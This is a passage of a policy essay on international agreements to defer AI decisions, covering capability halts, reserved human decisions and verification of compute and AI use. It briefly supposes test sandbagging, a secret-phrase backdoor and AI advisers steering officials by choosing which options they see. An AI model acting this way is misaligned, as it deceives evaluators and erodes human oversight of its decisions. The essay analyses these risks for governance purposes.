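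Scher and colleagues give the United States and China so much power because neither can achieve much alone. They estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The two vetoes would help a state that wants to wait. If A and B had such an agreement, B couldn't raise the limits just because it had grown impatient. But B could demand something unrelated, such as a trade concession, in return for agreeing to a change that A urgently needed.

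#### What the halt would miss

The draft would halt the development of better AI but let people keep using the AI they have. B could sign it and ask an existing system the next day whether to bind itself to fight over resources. If the advice was bad, B could still follow it, and the halt would have kept B from getting a better adviser.

This gap matters more as existing systems improve. Scher and colleagues wrote that if AI could already do much of the work of developing AI, an agreement would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be more invasive. GPT-6.2 Astra has a "High" rating for speeding up AI development, so their draft may already need these controls.

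The halt could also end too soon. Possible conditions for lifting it include years of success in aligning AI, consensus that the methods work, strong protection against misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. All four could be met without people understanding decision theory or moral status any better than when they signed. Scher and colleagues would let leaders add other conditions, such as dealing with unemployment or concentrated power, and a government that shares Dai's fears would want to add one about human judgement.

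An agreement that waits for human enhancement would also need to be careful about which research it restricts. Scher and colleagues leave room to restrict connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain, if it looks likely to lead to superintelligence. Human enhancement might draw on the same research, so the restriction could delay it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, and that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building.

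### An agreement on uses before deployment

A second group of proposals would let a state build advanced AI but have the state negotiate with its rivals before deploying it. Some people call this a short reflection, because it would complete part of the long reflection early.

Suppose A has strong evidence that B will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. A can accept this, threaten B or negotiate.

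States sometimes accept a rival's rise. Britain let the United States replace it as the leading power, and the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb. But great powers often resist. The political scientist Graham Allison counts 16 challenges to a leading power, 12 of which ended in war. If A accepts B's plan, B alone chooses its AI's goals and how much care to take.

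Threats could include sanctions, sabotage or military strikes. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, but it only delayed the programme. Against a state as strong as B, such measures might delay B by a year or two and start a war.

Negotiation looks better than the other two options mainly because they look so bad. The parties would first agree that nobody deploys an advanced system until its developer can show that it is aligned. They would then agree on the system's permitted uses and goals.

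Some uses of AI would be easy to approve, such as curing cancer or finding cleaner energy. Almost everyone outside the deploying state would reject other uses, such as spreading that state's official ideology. Many uses fall between these extremes. Basic physics research might produce new weapons, and a system that can deflect asteroids could also direct them at Earth. Human enhancement and the legal status of digital minds are also contested.

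This design is attractive here because it deals with values directly, but it also requires governments to settle them by a deadline. A and B could avoid settling most of them by approving only the easy uses and forbidding the rest until people understand them better. They would have to make an exception for human enhancement, because they can't put off deciding whether to enhance anyone if they are waiting for enhanced people to judge the hard questions.

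The proposal also assumes that advanced AI arrives suddenly, so that there is a clear moment before deployment. In 2026 companies were releasing slightly stronger models every few months, and no single release was the obvious occasion for a negotiation. A and B would probably need to agree on a trigger in advance, such as a test result, but B would then have a reason to make its system do badly on the test.

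### Limits on binding commitments

Christiano prefers a much narrower remedy, which is to restrict some binding commitments. A and B would give up only the power to make promises or threats that they couldn't take back. They could still build AI, compete and consult their systems about everything else.

This design has the advantage that B must reveal its breach to profit from it, because a commitment can make A yield only if A knows about it. This is unusual, since most forbidden activities work better in secret. The advantage is incomplete, because B could bind itself secretly and announce the commitment only when a dispute began.

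The hard part is deciding which commitments the agreement should forbid. Governments often bind themselves through treaties, constitutions, loans and promises to defend allies, and most of these commitments are useful. B's device is different because nobody can switch it off, whereas parliament can repeal a law and a state can leave a treaty, though usually with some bad consequences. The agreement could therefore forbid only commitments that no government could cancel within a stated time.

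A permanent ban would itself be an irreversible commitment, based on today's view that such commitments are dangerous. That view might be mistaken. In the desert example, the traveller would die if he couldn't bind himself to pay. A better agreement would run for a limited period and make exceptions for commitments that both sides want, such as one that guarantees a payment.

A and B would also have to decide what happens to commitments that already exist. If the agreement leaves them in force, each government has a reason to make as many as possible before it signs. An early cut-off date, such as the day talks were announced, would help, though a state that had bound itself before then would keep its advantage.

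### Decisions reserved to humans

The fourth design is a list of decisions that AI may not settle. Rivals have already agreed on something like this for nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Their agreement was a political statement rather than a treaty, and it didn't define control.

Two years later, Trump and Xi seem to have gone further when they met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

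The evidence for this agreement is thin. It didn't appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure "AI remains under human control". Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint declaration that day reaffirming that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, as News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports.

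Bessent's wording is also loose. He spoke of decisions that AI *makes*, with humans *involved*. An officer who approves every strike the system proposes is involved, even if the officer has no real control over the decisions. It is unclear whether the rule covers all military decisions or only major ones, or who decides which are major.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. Payne's simulated crises are another reason to worry about this reliance.

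Still, the diplomacy is encouraging because it suggests that rivals that wouldn't consider a halt on capability may accept a list of reserved decisions. Bessent saw no conflict between the understanding and the race, in which he wanted American companies to stay ahead. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The two sides may have reached the understanding partly because they give up almost nothing by making an unwritten promise.

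The precedent applies only partly to philosophical decisions. The use of a nuclear weapon is a single event that everyone would notice, and both governments fear that a machine might start a war by mistake. By contrast, a government settles the moral status of AI systems gradually, through rules on copying and deleting them, and may never see itself as having decided anything. Binding commitments are closer to the nuclear case, since installing a device that can start a war is a definite act and both sides have reason to fear it.

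### What companies and governments agreed in 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate how fast it advances, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step and OpenAI promised to match it, but the other two need agreement among rivals.

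Later that month, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company can stop complying if it decides waiting has become too expensive.

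The United States and China also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September. The White House said the two sides would meet by November, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Bessent said in a speech that the work had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. He also expected them to compare methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command".

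Frudd reports that, after Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, but that he wouldn't accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. That seems to rule out anything like the MIRI draft for now.

As officials and reporters have described them, these arrangements deal with testing, auditing, incidents and military operations. None covers decisions about values, so a government could comply with all of them while its AI decided which beings deserve moral concern or what share of the stars to claim.

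The incident channel might be the easiest to extend. A and B could use it to tell each other when they found an AI settling a reserved decision, as they would report an AI that had escaped from a test. They would first need to agree on what to report.

### A coalition without the main rival

If A can't reach agreement with B, it could start with friendly states. MacAskill gives the fullest plan of this kind in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill proposes that a group of democracies build AGI together and ban members from carrying out the largest training runs outside the project.

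The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with four countries the chip industry depends on: Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. China could join later as an ordinary member. Taiwan wouldn't be a founder, partly to make Chinese membership more likely.

The plan is relevant to a deferral because it gives several governments a say over the values of successor AI systems. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and decide most matters alone. But limiting the principles that developers train the AI to follow would be a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. One such limit might bar the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

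Approving those limits would require votes from Washington and at least five of the other eight founders. The nine founders together would hold 67% of the votes, just enough to decide without anyone else.

MacAskill's main argument, which he made to the podcast host Wiblin (2026), is that sharing control among democracies guards against the abuse of power. Any one democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian during the transition to advanced AI, he said, but five are unlikely all to do so. If each had an independent 20% chance, all five would turn authoritarian about once in 3,000 cases. The chances wouldn't be independent, though, because the same technology might undermine several democracies at once. Still, if several governments wrote the AI's principles together, each would have a reason to forbid it from helping a leader of another member state seize power.

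He also expects democracies to allow more moral reflection and compromise than authoritarian states, which is a reason to want democracies in charge of a deferral. But he acknowledges a "huge tension" between spreading power and creating a project that might monopolise the most powerful technology in the world. His main argument for the coalition is that it would be safer than a project run by the United States alone.

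The plan probably leaves out China, the rival that matters most. MacAskill lists this as a drawback compared with a project led by the United Nations, and says it could lead to racing or conflict. He would offer outsiders that stop training frontier models a share of the profits, access to some of the AI and promises to respect their sovereignty. China would have to trust a group in which it had little influence to keep those promises.

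The coalition would build AGI and eventually superintelligence rather than wait for wiser humans. Its members could train models of up to 10²⁷ FLOP without asking permission, a thousand times the MIRI limit. Its interim rules would be replaced within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A five-year limit would let members correct early mistakes, but human enhancement will probably take much longer.

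Whether B has to take part depends on the decision. Several democracies could review the values of their own AI systems without B, and a larger joint project might give them a longer lead and so more time for the review. But they couldn't end a commitment race without B, because B could still bind itself first, however carefully they reflected.

### A sample clause

Here is how an agreement between A and B might reserve one decision, whether to make a binding threat of force:

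1. Only human officials shall decide whether a Party binds itself to use force in a dispute over resources.
2. A Party binds itself if its government could not cancel the policy within 30 days.
3. Officials may obtain facts and forecasts from AI systems, but not recommendations on this decision.
4. Officials shall deliberate for at least a year and publish their reasons before the legislature votes.
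5. This Article ends when a panel of twenty people finds that humans can judge such commitments well without relying on AI. Each Party shall choose ten members, and at least eight of each ten must agree. The panel shall not vote during the first twenty years.

The clause would slow a commitment race but not end it, because B's officials could still bind B after a year of deliberation. A would at least get a year's warning. A stricter version would forbid all such commitments until the panel had voted.

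B could evade almost every line. It could give its AI's device to a private company or an ally, neither of which is a Party. It could describe a dispute over minerals as a matter of national security. It could threaten to destroy A's banks with a cyberattack and deny that this was force.

A worse flaw in the 30-day rule is that it allows a device that takes 29 days to switch off, and most crises would be over by then. If the drafters shorten the period to a day, the rule may forbid ordinary defences, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles before anyone can give an order.

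The ban on recommendations is also weak. Suppose the AI forecasts a 60% chance of losing the dispute if B stays flexible and 5% if B binds itself. Most officials would infer that the AI favors binding, even though it hasn't recommended anything. The AI also influences officials by choosing which outcomes to forecast. Requiring officials to write down their own view before they see any forecast might help, though they could learn to guess what the AI would say.

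Scher and colleagues' draft deals with a similar problem by presuming that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they claim to be doing. A and B could likewise presume that any device able to start hostilities without a fresh human order is a forbidden commitment, unless both have approved it. This would spare them from arguing about motives. It wouldn't help with officials who accept their AI's judgement and sign the order themselves.

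The exit condition is the hardest part to write. Without an agreed test of correctness, no examination can show that people have become good at these decisions, and the panel's agreement is only a substitute for one. B could appoint ten people who already want the Article to end and use AI to persuade A's ten, who might not realise where their new opinions came from. The drafters could instead require enhanced intelligence, which they could measure, but very clever people still disagree about decision theory. A fixed date would be the hardest condition to manipulate, although by then people might be no wiser than when they signed.

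## Checking whether the parties comply

Once A and B have signed the clause on binding threats, each will want to know whether the other is keeping to it. Some breaches of a deferral would require a data center, which a rival can see by satellite. A breach would be harder to detect if it only required a minister to stop questioning her AI's advice.

The most thorough technical study of such checks is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, a group led from Oxford. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers could split training among many small sites, training methods would improve quickly, and a treaty might have to cover secret military work. Even so, they conclude that states could verify rules on data-centre computation after about five years of serious effort, though not today. They expect five years of work to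 allow only limited checks on AI-enabled weapons.

### Chips and data centres

A can find B's largest data centres without B's cooperation. Satellite images show how big they are, and intelligence agencies can trace chip purchases and power supplies. These methods are available now, but they don't show what the chips are doing. A may also be unable to use what it learns, since publishing the evidence could expose the source.

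If B cooperates, inspectors can compare its list of declared chips with the equipment in each building, then leave cameras and other sensors to detect tampering. The United States and the Soviet Union managed more delicate inspections under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let their inspectors visit each other's missile sites. Inspectors in a data centre would see little worth stealing, provided B kept its AI chips away from military secrets.

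The world already has millions of AI chips, so inspectors couldn't keep re-examining them all. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors check everything once, then return for repairs, for random visits and whenever A demands an inspection.

B will find it much harder to show that it has no other chips. A can estimate how many B might be hiding by counting what B could have bought, because the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of those chips. If B bought 100,000 chips and inspectors have found 97,000, at most 3,000 are missing, unless B has a secret factory. Scher and colleagues also propose looking for unexplained electricity use and requiring owners to report their chips.

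Armies would probably object that inspections would let the enemy find and bomb their chips. As a speculative answer, Harack and colleagues suggest putting military AI chips in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container, and its owner would then hide it anywhere it liked while sensors inside kept reporting that nobody had opened it. The rival might still locate the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse and noting when the sensors reacted.

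### Training runs

A can use cryptographic commitments to check what B's chips have computed without seeing B's secrets. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data. It doesn't reveal the data, but if B later changed even one digit of the data, the string would no longer match.

B's data centre would produce commitments as it trained a model and send them to A. Later, B would take the real code, training data and model to a second data centre that both governments had inspected and were monitoring, ideally in a neutral country. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the commitments, test whether the training had followed the rules, report the result and delete the data. If everything worked, A would learn only whether B had complied. Both sides could read the testing software before it ran, so B could check that it wasn't built to steal the model.

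Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments. One uses confidential computing, a set of security features in some leading AI chips that lets an outsider confirm which program a chip ran without seeing the data. Harack and colleagues thought states might introduce it quickly because the features already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the current versions on AI chips don't support work spread over several chips, whereas a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. Nvidia has said it will extend the support in a future generation. Until then, the method suits small checks better than whole training runs.

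The other way is to attach verification devices to the network cables and commit to all the traffic that passes through. Harack and colleagues estimate that focused teams might design, build and install these devices in as little as several months. New mechanisms inside the AI chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design new chips and replace enough of the old ones. A would also struggle to trust these mechanisms, since nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. The network devices can be much simpler, and the two sides could make them together in an older factory.

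The estimate of several months covers only the devices. Serious work on the whole system would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale checks. The neutral data centre may be the slowest part. Governments could start building it now, but nobody has publicly shown how to protect such a site from a determined attack by a capable state, and the centre would hold both sides' secrets.

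Newer work has focused on the network approach. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint and a time for everything that enters or leaves a data centre. On request, B would have to show that its declared work accounts for all of that traffic. This would expose undeclared computation, but the proposal deliberately does not cover whether the declared work obeys the rules.

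### Kinds of computation

Verifying a halt on capability requires distinguishing training, which makes new AI systems, from inference, which runs existing ones. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips for this purpose. Scher and colleagues hope to replace some of those inspections later with tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips.

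Electricity use offers a less intrusive clue, because different kinds of computing draw power in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current into an Nvidia H200 chip during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. In some recordings, the experimenters hid periods of training inside a job declared as inference, which is the right test because a government that wanted to cheat would do the same. But the measurements come from one type of chip, and a treaty would need the method to work across whole data centres against an opponent with years to prepare.

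Power readings can also reveal too much. An attacker who takes a thousand readings a second can extract data from a chip even when confidential computing protects it. Totals over longer periods are much safer for B, but they make short bursts of training easier to hide.

None of these methods catches research that people do on a whiteboard. If B's scientists secretly find a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, they can share it in a conversation. A would have to rely on interviewing scientists, using informants and tracking well-known researchers' movements, which are all weaker methods than counting chips.

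### What people ask the AI

Under a decision deferral, B may train and use powerful AI, so A needs to know what B uses it for. Harack and colleagues think AI use is generally harder to regulate than AI development. People use models in many places, often for private matters, and a small amount of use can do great harm. Most methods for proving that a particular model produced a particular answer also take many times longer than producing the answer.

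A and B could check compliance before, during or after each use of a model. Before B's officials ask anything, B could show that its machines will load only an approved model with approved restrictions. While the model runs, a monitoring program could block questions on forbidden subjects. Both of these checks can prevent a breach. Computers in the neutral data centre could also examine the records afterwards, but this can only reveal a breach that has already happened.

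Checking every record afterwards might take too much work, so the computers could examine a random sample. B would have to commit to all its records before anyone picked the sample, so that it couldn't swap in compliant ones. If one question in a thousand broke the rules, a sample of 3,000 would include at least one violation about 95% of the time. But B needs to ask only once whether to bind itself to fight. If it hides that question among a million others, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including it.

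Blocking the question beforehand would therefore protect A better, but only if a computer can recognise the question. A filter could easily stop "Should we bind ourselves?" but would have more trouble catching permitted forecasts that amount to a recommendation.

The necessary technology is fairly close. *Beyond Training* (2026) assesses a method for proving that a particular model gave a particular answer inside a protected part of the hardware. Companies could provide such proofs within two to three years if a regulator required them. At the time of the assessment, Google's and Amazon's main AI services didn't offer them to users, and Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such feature.

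B would be giving up more privacy here than at any earlier stage. A government's questions to its AI reveal what it fears and plans, so a single failed check about threats would tell A that B had been thinking about making a threat. B might ask that nobody examine the records for several years. That would protect its secrets, but A would learn about a binding commitment too late to do anything about it.

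B could also use unmonitored machines. Scher and colleagues would leave 16 H100 chips unmonitored, which is enough to run many existing models, and a cabinet could ask those models a great many questions.

### Advising and deciding

Suppose A could overcome all of this and read every word that B's AI produced. It finds a memo that recommends binding the state to fight for its share of a resource. B's ministers might read the memo, argue about it for a year, consult people who disagree and then vote in favour. Or they might wait out the year without thinking about it and then cast the same vote. The AI gave advice in the first case and settled the decision in the second, even though the chips ran the same computation in both.

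Harack and colleagues describe a milder version of the problem. A model that searches software for weaknesses may run the same computation whether its users want to repair the software or break into it. Their system can apply only rules that a computer can check against digital records, so it can't cover a minister's private thoughts.

They also consider weapons whose AI has no access to the trigger. Inspectors could confirm this by examining the hardware, but the owner might have another automated system send the order to fire from elsewhere. In B's case, an obedient official could send the order instead, and B would still nominally have a human in charge.

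In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies this distinction to organisations that buy AI advice. If the AI draws up the options and describes the trade-offs, it can gain real authority even though managers still sign off on every decision. Kokotajlo's child king is an extreme case because he has all the formal authority but hardly any real authority.

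Suppose B's AI considers twenty policies and shows the minister three. She studies them, rejects the AI's favourite and picks another. She has used her own judgement, but if she would have preferred one of the seventeen she never saw, the AI had more influence on the outcome than she did.

A treaty can give humans formal authority, and each party can check much of this by reading the other's laws and watching its parliament vote. But a deferral is meant to protect real authority, which leaves much less evidence.

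### When review becomes routine approval

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, say that someone delegates when they adopt an AI's recommendation, or its way of framing a question, in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought of their own. By this definition, B's officials could delegate a decision without anyone giving the AI permission to make it. Reviewers who lack the time, information or motivation to contest what the AI says end up approving it automatically.

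Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that nobody has enough evidence to say how common this is. Research on older kinds of automation has found that some people trust machines too much, while others stop using them after seeing a mistake.

Someone who is neither lazy nor biased may still rely on an AI that is worse at a task than they are. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026), by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, workers choose rationally whether to do a task themselves, accept the AI's answer or check it first. Suppose an official gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, the paper's illustrative figures. She can't spot the AI's mistakes, and being right rather than wrong is worth 14 units to her. Doing the work herself makes her 10 percentage points more likely to be right, which is worth 1.4 units. If she values avoiding the effort at 1.3 units, she does all the work herself.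 If she values it at 1.5, she accepts every answer the AI gives.

Her ministry would rather she kept working. In the same illustration, a right answer is worth 26 units to the ministry, so it loses 2.6 units from the switch. It gains less than half a unit from the effort she saves.

Because the change is sudden, A's inspectors could find B's officials reviewing advice conscientiously in March, and a slightly heavier workload could end the practice by June. Under the model, philosophical decisions also seem especially vulnerable to this lapse. People check an AI's work because they expect to find errors, and careful checking brings little reward where nobody agrees on what counts as an error. But the model describes single tasks with right and wrong answers, and officials may take more care over a decision about war than over routine paperwork.

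### Partial remedies

B could require its officials to write down their own views and reasons before they consult an AI. If B sent A a cryptographic commitment to each document on the day it was written, nobody could backdate the reasons. But A still couldn't tell whether an official had copied them from an AI on her own phone, or repeated what an AI had told her the month before.

A would also learn from the documents when B was prepared to fight. Harack and colleagues suggest that a human assessor could examine such sensitive material in a closed facility and send out only a yes or no for each judgement. Since nobody can wipe a person's memory, the assessor might have to accept restrictions on later employment or, in an extreme case, spend years in isolation. Here, assessors could count how often officials departed from the AI's recommendation. Following it 200 times out of 200 would look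 suspicious, but a good adviser and a good minister may agree that often. B could also improve its score by rejecting the AI's advice on unimportant matters.

Independent second opinions would make it harder for one system to control what officials see. Park cites earlier economic work on competing advocates who each present selective evidence but keep one another in check. B could have two AI systems argue opposite sides, or give the question to a group of people who don't use AI. But two systems with similar training may share blind spots. The officials would still have to choose between arguments without a way to test which is correct, and they might choose the more persuasive one.

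Auditors could look for options the AI left out by asking it the same question many times, changing the emphasis and the circumstances, and recording every recommendation it made. Park ran a similar test on versions of GPT, Claude and Llama with 20 two-option scenarios. For Llama, he could compare the model before and after alignment training, in which a developer adjusts a model towards chosen values. The aligned version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason. In separate ranking tasks, alignment also changed whose interests the model put first.

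Park calculates how much pressure is needed to change a recommendation. If a model normally picks one option with probability *p*, the smallest shift that brings it to an even split is −½ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)). This is 0.51 when *p* is 90% and 1.61 when it is 99%, so the second model needs a shift about three times as large. An auditor who found a model like the second advising B's cabinet would have reason to doubt that the ministers' objections could change its advice. Still, some recommendations ought to be rigid, and no audit can find an option that neither the AI nor the auditors have thought of.

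An aide can see that ministers are signing papers they haven't read, which no sensor can record. An agreement could protect people like her when they report a breach, and it could let A interview B's staff. Harack and colleagues see severe limits to relying on such witnesses when the stakes are high, because B could keep them away from the interviewers or hire only loyal people. B might also refuse interviews for reasons other than hiding a breach. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him.

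Inspectors inside AI laboratories could watch how developers choose the next system's values and who makes the final decision. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to accept independent evaluators, so this may be the easiest remedy to start. However, the inspectors would learn trade secrets, and they would miss whatever happened after the system left the laboratory. For example, a laboratory that kept every promise might still sell its model to a government that then obeyed the model.

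Together, these remedies would probably catch a careless government, or help an honest one notice that its officials had stopped thinking. But a government determined to cheat could evade all of them by asking its officials to stage a deliberation whose outcome was already decided.

### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly a ban can fail when nobody can check compliance. It opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty did not provide for routine inspections.

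The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention. Within two years of signing the treaty, it began to build Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian drug industry. By the 1980s the whole secret programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States raised its suspicions the next year, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Clear evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, 17 years after the ban took effect.

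According to Harack and colleagues, the treaty still has no formal system of verification, partly because defensive and offensive research look so alike. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to learn a great deal about the civilian biotechnology industry, including its trade secrets. AI advice has a very similar dual use to a fermenter, which can make either a vaccine or a weapon. But the Soviet programme had factories and a fatal accident that outsiders could detect, whereas B could let its AI settle a strategy with the help of only a dozen officials.

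The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. President Nixon is said to have reasoned that if anyone attacked the country with germs, it could answer with nuclear weapons. A state can accept a ban it can't verify if a rival who cheats still won't gain a decisive advantage.

### How long a breach stays hidden

If A has the same chance *p* of discovering a breach each year, the breach stays hidden for *n* years with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 30%, the chance that it stays hidden for five years is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The table also shows how much finding nothing lowers A's estimate of the chance that B is cheating, if that estimate starts at 30%.

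| Yearly chance of detection | Still hidden after one month | Still hidden after five years | A's suspicion after five years without a discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.6% | 77% | 25% |
| 10% | 99% | 59% | 20% |
| 30% | 97% | 17% | 7% |
| 60% | 93% | 1% | 0.4% |

If A has a 30% chance each year of detecting cheating by B, finding none for five years is good evidence that B is complying. If the annual chance is only 5%, the same result is almost no evidence, because A would probably have found nothing even if B had been cheating throughout.

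The Soviet programme went 14 years without clear exposure, from the start of the ban to Pasechnik's defection. If the yearly chance of exposure had been 30%, the chance of going that long unexposed would have been less than 1%. At about 5% a year, it would have been roughly even. One case can't establish a rate, and American suspicions began much earlier, but 30% looks optimistic for a breach that leaves so little to find.

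A can improve its chance of catching B by combining several methods. Three independent checks that each have an 11% chance of catching B in a given year have about a 30% chance together. If all three depend on the same official telling the truth, though, they are little better than one check.

Even a 30% annual chance of detecting a breach does little to stop a quick one. If B needs a month to install a device that commits it to fight, it has a 97% chance of finishing before A finds out. A slow breach, such as years of relying on AI for grand strategy, gives A more time to detect it. Faster detection also makes cheating less attractive, as long as A can still respond when it finds out.

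More sensitive checks can produce more false accusations. If A has a 5% chance each year of wrongly concluding that B has cheated, there is a 64% chance that it will do so at least once in twenty years. The risk of a false accusation is greatest for checks on human judgement, because an honest cabinet and a captured one may produce the same records.

### Which deferrals can be verified

Capability deferral is the easier kind to verify. With a few years of preparation, A could probably detect most large training runs in B's declared data centres and roughly estimate the most B could be doing elsewhere. It would be less sure about small runs, and it would have little idea whether B's researchers were secretly improving their methods.

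Under decision deferral, A could verify that B's parliament had voted, that the required year had passed and that B's declared AI systems refused certain questions, but not that people had determined the outcome. Compliance would be easier to verify where a decision leaves something to inspect or has to become public. For example, B would have to launch a ship to claim a star, and would have to reveal a binding threat to gain from it. A could also test the values of a new AI system before B released it, although a developer might train the system to behave differently after receiving a secret phrase.

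Decisions about grand strategy and the moral status of AI systems leave the least evidence to inspect. B's compliance with a deferral of either would depend mostly on whether it wanted to comply, so A should agree to one only if it could tolerate a breach it never discovered. A would have much firmer evidence about a halt on training, but in 2026 that was the kind of deferral governments were least willing to accept.

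## Responding to breaches and keeping the agreement in force for decades

However good the checks are, A will sometimes accuse B of a breach that never happened. Over decades, false alarms will probably far outnumber real breaches, so the agreement won't last long unless it can survive them.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose the agreement covers 50 sites in B, and one of them is in breach. Inspectors catch 80% of breaches but wrongly flag 5% of compliant sites. In an average round, they flag 0.8 sites in breach and 2.45 compliant ones (5% of 49), so a flagged site has about a one in four chance (0.8/3.25) of being in breach.

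These inspectors are fairly good, since a flag raises the chance that a site is guilty from 2% to 25%. Most flags are still false because innocent sites far outnumber guilty ones, and each round has a 92% chance of at least one false flag. If A punished every flagged site severely, it would punish about three innocent sites for each guilty one.

A can be much surer that a flagged site is in breach by checking it again. If another team uses an independent method with the same error rates, a site that both teams flag is in breach about 84% of the time. But both teams will flag a site that is in breach only 64% of the time, so more breaches will go undetected.

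Checks on human judgement would produce worse odds. Suppose A's assessors look for captured ministries, meaning those that have stopped thinking for themselves. They catch 60% of the captured ministries and wrongly flag 20% of the others. If one ministry in 50 is captured, only about one in 17 flagged ministries is captured. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured real ones.

### Graduated responses

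How sure A needs to be of a breach before responding depends on how much harm the response would do if B were innocent. If a flagged site is guilty one time in four, a response makes sense only if it does less than a third as much harm to an innocent B as it does good against a guilty one. A request for an explanation easily meets this condition, unlike a missile strike. If the chance of guilt is 84%, the harm could be up to about five times the good.

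So A should start with cheap responses and move on to expensive ones only as the evidence improves:

| Response | When A might use it | What happens if B is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | After any flag | B loses a little time |
| Inspect by a different method | B's explanation doesn't account for the evidence | B reveals some secrets |
| Withdraw access to chips or markets | Independent checks agree | Both sides lose trade, and B may retaliate |
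| Suspend some of A's own obligations | B continues the breach after a deadline | B now has evidence that A is defecting |
| Coerce B through threats, sabotage or force | The breach could do grave, irreversible harm and nothing milder would stop it | A may have started a war |

The United States went through a similar sequence over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. In 2014 it publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. Years of talks and some sanctions did not settle the dispute, and the United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty six months later. Russia deployed the missile during those years instead of returning to compliance.

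Some breaches of a deferral would be much faster than that. B could finish installing a device that commits it to fight while diplomats were still exchanging letters. The agreement could require B to stop work at a flagged site as soon as A asks for clarification, for perhaps 30 days at most. If B were innocent, it would lose a month, which is a short delay for decisions that were supposed to wait for decades anyway. The agreement would also need to limit how often A could do this, or A could use false alarms to hold up B's other projects.

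Trade sanctions work only if B still has something to lose. The United States had already tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips before the two leaders met in Shenzhen, so threatening to withhold those chips after a breach would be less effective. Promising to restore access might be more effective. Scher and colleagues would offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and use economic sanctions only if this wasn't enough. A coalition could also withdraw those benefits after a breach and restore them when the breach ended.

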